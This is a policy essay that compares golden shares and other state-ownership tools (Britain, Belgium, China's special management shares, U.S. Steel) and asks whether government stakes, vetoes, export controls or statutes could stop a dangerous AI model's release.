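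In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's £1 share in the airport operator BAA (case C-98/01). The share capped holdings at 15% and gave the government a veto over the sale of certain airports. Britain argued that this was ordinary company law, since the restrictions were in BAA's articles and investors had bought their shares knowing about them. The court disagreed because the government had used its public powers to put the restrictions there. Britain gave up the share, and in 2006 a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA.

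A European state that wanted a veto over an AI developer such as Mistral would therefore do best to copy Belgium. It would need to name particular assets or decisions, tie each veto to a specific threat to public security, set short deadlines, and let the company challenge a refusal in court. A power to block anything "against the national interest" would probably fail, as France's did. A veto meant to protect the value of the state's shares or keep profits at home would probably fail too, because those aims are financial. After the BAA ruling, a government could not avoid the test by getting the company to put the veto in its own articles.

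The 2002 judgments concerned companies that the state had once owned. Mistral has always been private, so the court might require a stronger reason before letting a state impose a veto on it.

### China's special management shares

China's version, the special management share, gives the state a small stake in an internet company's key subsidiary. The data firm Sayari (2026) traces it to a 2013 reform proposal by President Xi Jinping, under which a government fund would take a small stake in a large media company. The company could then raise private and foreign money while the state kept some influence. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took up the idea in 2017.

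Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, sold 1% of its subsidiary Beijing Weimeng Technology in April 2020. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that the buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and belonged to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the regulator and the finance ministry had set up. The buyer also got "veto rights over certain matters related to content decision" and over some future fundraising, according to the company filing quoted in ETCentric's *China Boosts Control by Buying Stakes in ByteDance, Weibo*.

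ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made a similar deal in April 2021. It sold 1% of its Chinese subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, to a company with three state owners: the same internet fund, the national broadcaster and an investment arm of the Beijing city government. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the buyer chose one of the subsidiary's three directors but got no stake in the holding company that owns TikTok. The price was 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in TikTok owner ByteDance*. That was exactly 1% of the subsidiary's registered capital, an accounting figure it had just raised to 200 million yuan. ByteDance was one of the world's most valuable private companies, so this was very unlikely to be a market price.

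One director in three cannot win a board vote, so the formal power comes from special rights such as the state's veto over content at Weibo. The board seat also lets the state see plans early. Not every state holding includes such rights. *Beijing owns stakes in ByteDance, Weibo domestic entities, records show* lists the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk among the internet fund's investments, but investment alone does not mean that the fund has a veto.

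No published study appears to have measured how special management shares change what companies do. The closest, Cao, Xuan and colleagues' *Governance by One-Lot Shares* (2024), examined whether a Chinese policy experiment protected small shareholders by having a quasi-official investor own a tiny number of shares in listed companies. That is a different purpose from controlling content, so the paper's results cannot settle the question.

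A good study of the shares' effect would be difficult to design because the regulator behind them already supervises these companies. According to ETCentric, it regularly sent officials to internet platforms in 2021 to give guidance on censorship. Chinese platforms with no state shareholder also remove content on official orders. If Weibo became more cautious after April 2020, a researcher would have to separate the effect of the share from the regulator's other actions, including its wider crackdown on technology companies that began later that year. The share may mainly give the state earlier warning and a quieter way to object.

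### The U.S. Steel share

The U.S. government got a golden share in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Nippon agreed to the purchase in December 2023, but President Biden blocked it in January 2025 after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that examines foreign purchases for security risks. President Trump reopened the case and let the deal close in June 2025. In return, Nippon signed a national security agreement, promised to invest $11 billion and gave the government one "class G" share with no economic value.

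Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant article of the June 2025 charter. Without consent, U.S. Steel may not:

- change its charter or name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home out of the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the promised investment;
- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other plant before 18 June 2035, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control;
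- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- make a material acquisition of a competing American business;
- let its average price over six months fall below 85% of a published market index;
- accept most direct financial help from the Japanese government;
- make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel in the United States, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers;
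- go against the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade cases.

Some of these are obviously connected to keeping steel production in the country. The price floor is harder to explain on security grounds. It stops U.S. Steel from undercutting its American competitors, which helps those competitors and costs steel buyers money.

The charter names Donald Trump personally. While he is president, he or someone he designates must give consent. At any other time, consent must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the agreement. In a letter to the company dated 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the class G share. He delegated the consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and used a separate right to appoint David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as a director. The letter cites a later version of the charter, so the wording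 of the vetoes may have changed since June.

The government first relied on the share within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City that the plant would stop processing steel slabs in November, though the company would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow it. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and promised to supply the plant with slabs "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

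The White House credited "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" in a statement quoted by TribLive, which is more exact than calling this a veto, as many accounts do. Because the company gave in, nobody had to decide whether the plan broke the charter, which was arguable given the exception for temporary idling.

The Granite City plant has since recovered. U.S. Steel began restarting one of the plant's two blast furnaces in December 2025, had it producing by the end of March and hired about 400 people. The company attributes all of this to customer demand (U.S. Steel, 2026). If so, the government's intervention kept the plant available until the market improved but did not cause the improvement. The government's veto over closing the plant expires in June 2027.

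The share leaves gaps in protection for the workers it was supposed to help. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that it does not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants, one of the union's main objections to the takeover. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor, thinks the share could still strengthen the union in contract talks, since some job protections are already in place. But he calls it a "wild card" under a president who does not define himself by support for unions. Other labour experts expect the company to be more hesitant to raise wages, because it now has less freedom to change its plans if the market turns.

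Bauerle Danzman, of the Atlantic Council think tank, considered the government's options for enforcing a refusal relatively weak. But the government can rely on more than the charter. The White House order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* prohibits the takeover unless the companies sign the security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". A serious breach would therefore put Nippon's ownership of the whole company in question, which probably worries it more than a lawsuit over one plant.

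The companies would have a hard time challenging the golden share in court. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that judges cannot review a president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security. They can review the terms of the resulting agreement, but only against the threat as the executive defines it. Constitutional claims remain possible, but the comment finds none that looks promising. It also defends the share as policy, because ordinary CFIUS agreements set fixed prohibitions, while a veto lets the company argue for an action and the government approve it if conditions have changed.

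That flexibility exists because the charter sets no test for when the president may refuse consent. An American company seeking consent under such a charter therefore cannot show that it is entitled to it. France's golden share failed in court in 2002 because it also lacked such a test.

The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”* suggests that shareholders could sue directors for breaching their fiduciary duties by accepting the veto. This is unlikely at U.S. Steel, where Nippon now owns all the ordinary shares and agreed to the terms, but the risk would be much more serious at a company with thousands of outside investors. CFIUS reviews foreign investment, so the government could not use it to demand a golden share from an American AI developer unless a foreign investor was buying in.

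### How the four compare

| | Britain (BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce) | Belgium (gas networks) | China (Weibo subsidiary) | United States (U.S. Steel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Foreign holdings, nationality of top posts, some asset sales | Strategic assets and related board decisions | Some content decisions and fundraising | Plants, investment, pay, prices, sourcing, acquisitions |
| **Holder** | A government minister or department | The energy minister | A fund set up by the internet regulator and finance ministry | Trump or his designee; two departments when he is not president |
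| **Criteria for refusing** | Left to ministers | A threat to national energy policy, with written reasons | None published | None in the charter |
| **Duration** | No end date | As long as the state keeps the share | No end date published | Share is permanent; several vetoes expire from 2027 to 2035 |
| **Review by courts** | Possible, but ministers have wide discretion | Full review of each decision | Little realistic prospect | Very limited |

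Belgium's share is the best designed of these, but there is little evidence of what it could do in a crisis. In 1998, four years after creating it, the Belgian government told the Commission that it had never used the share's powers. The U.S. Steel share has the fewest legal limits and produced the clearest result, since the company reversed its decision within weeks. This was fast partly because the share has no criteria for its use, so Lutnick did not have to prove anything before he called the company. A later administration could therefore approve a closure just as quickly, without giving a reason.

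## Whether ownership would give control over dangerous AI

U.S. Steel could reverse its decision on Granite City because the plant was still standing, but an AI developer cannot always take back a release. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can keep running it, whatever the company or the government later decides.

Suppose an American developer has trained a model that can break into the software that runs power stations, according to the company's tests. The safety staff want to hold the model back, but the chief executive wants to release it in two weeks because a rival has just launched something similar. The chief executive also wants to start training a larger successor the day it is released.

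### What each holding would let the government do

With a passive 5% stake, the government would probably learn about the model when the public did. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a shareholder can demand to see certain company records, but the company has five business days to answer, and a court fight over a refusal would last longer than the two weeks. The right covers board papers, so the government could get the test results only if someone had shown them to the board.

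Shareholders don't vote on product releases. But OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders who together own 2% of such a company can sue directors who neglect that balance. A government with 5% could sue unless it had waived that right, but judges defer to directors who made an informed decision. The department that managed the shares, as Commerce does for Intel, would decide whether to sue.

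Half the votes and board seats would give the government much better information, since directors can ask for test results and a board can meet within a day. Stopping a release would be harder, and would depend on whether the board has to approve it. Suppose the government has four of eight directors and the other four back the chief executive. The government's directors would need a fifth vote to stop a release if the company leaves that decision to its chief executive, but their four votes could block one that needs board approval. The same applies to training runs, so a law meant to give the public a veto should specify which decisions need board approval. Under the Sanders bill, these directors would answer to the fund's seven commissioners, which would prevent any one official from controlling the decision but could slow it down.

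A golden share covering training, release, transfers of weights and changes of control would be the best form of ownership for controlling dangerous AI. The company could not lawfully go ahead without the government's consent, so a slow official would delay a model rather than let it through unreviewed. The charter could require the company to submit its test results with each request. But the decision might belong to the president alone, as it does at U.S. Steel, and someone in government would have to understand the results. Saif Khan, a Biden administration technology adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained in June 2026 that the Trump administration had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work".

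Even this veto has gaps. The charter would have to define a training run, probably by the amount of computing it uses. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which discusses the same problem in regulation, points out that a developer can structure its computing to stay under a threshold, or make a finished model more capable with further training that uses little computing. The company could also use an unreleased model for its own research, unless the charter covered internal use too. And if the company published the weights in breach of the charter, a court could declare the release void, but the ruling would not remove the copies already downloaded.

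### The case for a public owner

Sanders wants the public to have a say before anyone is hurt. In his op-ed, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, he argued that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". A director can object before the company releases a model, whereas courts award damages after the harm and regulators often act only once a product is on sale.

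Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, are more concerned with legitimacy. They ask whether the public will get "any meaningful say" in how a handful of AI companies remake work and public debate. They defend public ownership but criticise the Trump administration for taking its stakes, including the one in Intel, with almost no public discussion. They also say that public shareholdings in companies abroad, including Volkswagen, limit the offshoring of jobs.

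Volkswagen is a less encouraging example for safety. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and had two seats on the supervisory board while the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators, not the state's representatives, uncovered the fraud in 2015, after university researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. Directors depend heavily on what managers report, which would be a serious weakness in the power-station example if the managers played down the tests to secure the release.

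Supporters also want directors who do not have to put profit first. The Sanders bill would give the fund's representatives that freedom, but directors of a public benefit corporation already have much of it. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a release. The bill would mainly add directors who do not need investors' approval to keep their seats.

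### Owning a company and regulating it

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but expect ownership to defeat them. They argue in Schneier on Security that if Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion, the public's holding would double too, so the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Suppose that holding back the model in the power-station example cuts the developer's value by a tenth. If the company is worth $852 billion, as OpenAI was, a government with a 5% stake loses about $4 billion and a government with a 50% stake loses about $43 billion. The official who ordered the delay would have to justify that loss to everyone expecting a dividend.

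There are already signs of this behaviour. In the CFR podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby recounts how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged technology executives, including Apple's Tim Cook, to consider Intel when they needed chips. Lower Saxony's premier admitted in 2017 that he had sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech about the diesel scandal to check before he gave it.

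Schneier and Nathan Sanders use Norway as their main example. They say the country's wealth fund has not made oil companies greener, and that the government's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. But the fund owns small stakes in foreign oil companies, while the government depends on oil mainly through taxes and its direct ownership of Norwegian fields. Taxes, including the one they favour on data centres' energy use, can therefore create the same conflict. The fund's technology shares are a better example of ownership creating such a conflict. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions during a review, after the finance minister warned that the rules could force it to sell some of the largest American technology companies.

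*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) offers the most practical proposal, which is to put the shares in a separate fund, cap or suspend their votes, and leave safety rules to independent regulators. This would reduce the government's conflict of interest, though the politicians the regulators answer to would still know what a delay cost the fund. It would also give up the votes the government was supposed to use to stop a dangerous model. The Sanders bill keeps the votes and tells the fund's directors to pursue public safety, but it ties payments to the public to the value of the shares.

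### Favoured companies

*AI*, a paper from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, warns that developers could use their connection to a government shareholder to win contracts and get rules that keep newcomers out. Customers might also choose a model because it pleased the White House. Kalash, who thinks a small stake could serve companies as "political insurance", would require open tenders and leave competition authorities free to investigate. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the government's reason to favour one of them, but it would still have a reason to protect them all from start-ups in which it had no stake.

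The American Action Forum also objects to one owner having representatives on every rival's board, because they would manage the industry as a whole and weaken competition. But common ownership could improve safety. The chief executive in the example wants to release the model because a rival has launched one, and an owner with seats at both companies could hold both models back. The Sanders bill gives the fund those seats but forbids it to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, so the bill might bring the harms of common ownership without this benefit.

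### Whether state ownership harms technology companies

R Street, another free-market think tank, claims that government ownership of technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". None of the three cases it offers supports such a broad claim.

The first is Deutsche Telekom. After its privatization in 1996, the German state remained a large shareholder, and the company protected its old copper network while German broadband fell behind Scandinavia's. Something other than state ownership must explain much of that gap, because the Swedish state was also a large shareholder in Telia, the Norwegian state owned more than half of Telenor, and Britain's BT, fully private since 1993, was also slow to replace copper.

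R Street itself calls the results at Airbus "mixed". Governments created Airbus because private investors had not produced a European rival to Boeing, and it later overtook Boeing in deliveries. Politicians did interfere, however. When production problems delayed the A380 airliner by two years in 2006, the leaders of France and Germany negotiated over which country would lose jobs.

The Renault case was about voting rights, not technology. In 2015 France temporarily raised its stake from 15% to almost 20%, at a cost of about $1.3 billion, to defeat a resolution that would have denied double votes to long-term shareholders, including France. R Street calls this a golden share, but France used ordinary shares and a general law. The case is still a reason to be wary of passive stakes, because a government can buy more shares or change the rules when it wants more power.

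The cases do show that governments use their shares to protect jobs and their own influence. Such politics might slow an AI developer somewhat, but it is hard to judge how much from telephone networks and aircraft. In the power-station example, some delay is intended.

### One person's veto

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders plan because he expected a government that controls AI to use it for mass surveillance, to rewrite history and to withhold benefits from people who do not conform. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. A president whose consent was needed to release a model might give it in exchange for changes to what the model tells users about an election.

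A narrow veto modelled on Belgium's golden shares would make this harder, especially if its terms excluded the content of lawful answers. A commission could hold the veto instead of the president. These safeguards would not help much against a president who made the threat privately, especially if the company also needed federal contracts. Sacks's worry also applies to government powers unrelated to shares. Leaving every decision to a few chief executives concentrates power too.

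In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah comes closest to endorsing a golden share for AI companies. He doubts that the government could raise much money from a stake without selling it. He thinks the main benefit is regulatory, and that the government would need a golden share to obtain it. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose academic plan is behind the Sanders bill, propose only limited governance rights. Avi-Yonah also warns that voters may blame a government shareholder for harm it failed to prevent, which could deter politicians from investing. Fear of blame might also make them more careful with a veto if they had one.

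If control is the main benefit, the government may not need shares. Avi-Yonah suggests that governments may eventually need to treat AI the way American governments treated railways and power companies, which they supervised closely but usually did not own.

### Soft nationalization in practice

Soft nationalization is state control of a private company through regulation, contracts, export controls and informal pressure, without ownership. In 2024, the AI research group Convergence Analysis applied the idea to AI developers in *Soft Nationalization*, which argued that the US government was unlikely to seize the companies in a new Manhattan Project and would instead add controls one at a time as its security worries grew. The controls it listed included inspections, security clearances, licences for training and government shareholdings. A member of the group wrote in the discussion that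 "ownership of frontier AI is not the same as control of frontier AI".

Events in 2026 largely followed that forecast. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order made participation voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

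Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had first asked the company, unsuccessfully, to pause the release, according to Axios reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), and the company had 90 minutes to comply (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June.

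OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. OpenAI objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, a critic of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the former Trump White House adviser Dean Ball, also describes the voluntary programme as a licensing system in practice.

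### Shares compared with other controls

These powers would give the government more ways to act on the power-station model than a passive stake would. It could test the model before release if the company agreed to early access. If the company refused, Commerce could send a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, which set a 90-minute deadline, and no board could act that quickly. But Fable 5 was already on sale when Commerce acted, whereas a golden share would have required Anthropic to ask the government before launching it. Even early review doesn't guarantee that the government will act before a launch. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, notes that the American and British governments had both examined Fable 5 before it was released.

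Export controls are poorly suited to the planned training run because training a model in Texas exports nothing. But the June order did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, so Commerce could perhaps disrupt a run by barring such staff from the project, though this would be an indirect way to regulate safety.

The legal basis is uncertain in other ways. Rozenshtein calls the government's authority "plausible" but the facts murky. For years, Commerce Department guidance treated the use of someone else's computer over the internet as a service, so it is debatable whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an export. Anthropic would have had trouble testing this in court, because export control law exempts these decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A golden share has a firmer legal basis once it is in a company's charter, but the government first needs a deal or a law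 to put it there.

The government has been more open about its shareholdings than about its reviews of AI models. Intel's agreement and U.S. Steel's charter are public. The administration completed its framework for reviewing AI models in August without publishing it, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. For example, the Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other.

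Neither golden shares nor export controls do much about foreign developers. An American golden share binds only the company that issued it, so it could not stop a Chinese developer from releasing an equally dangerous model. Export controls can keep American models from foreign users, but Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that they cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. War on the Rocks warns that each sudden cut-off gives customers abroad a reason to choose a Chinese model. Shares can earn money for the Treasury, which blocking a model does not, but a government can also raise money by taxing AI companies.

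Congress could also create a veto by statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, much like a golden share but without a separate deal with each company. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine test results without relying on a summary for the board. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Before then, a developer with a dangerous model would face the powers that the government used against Anthropic.
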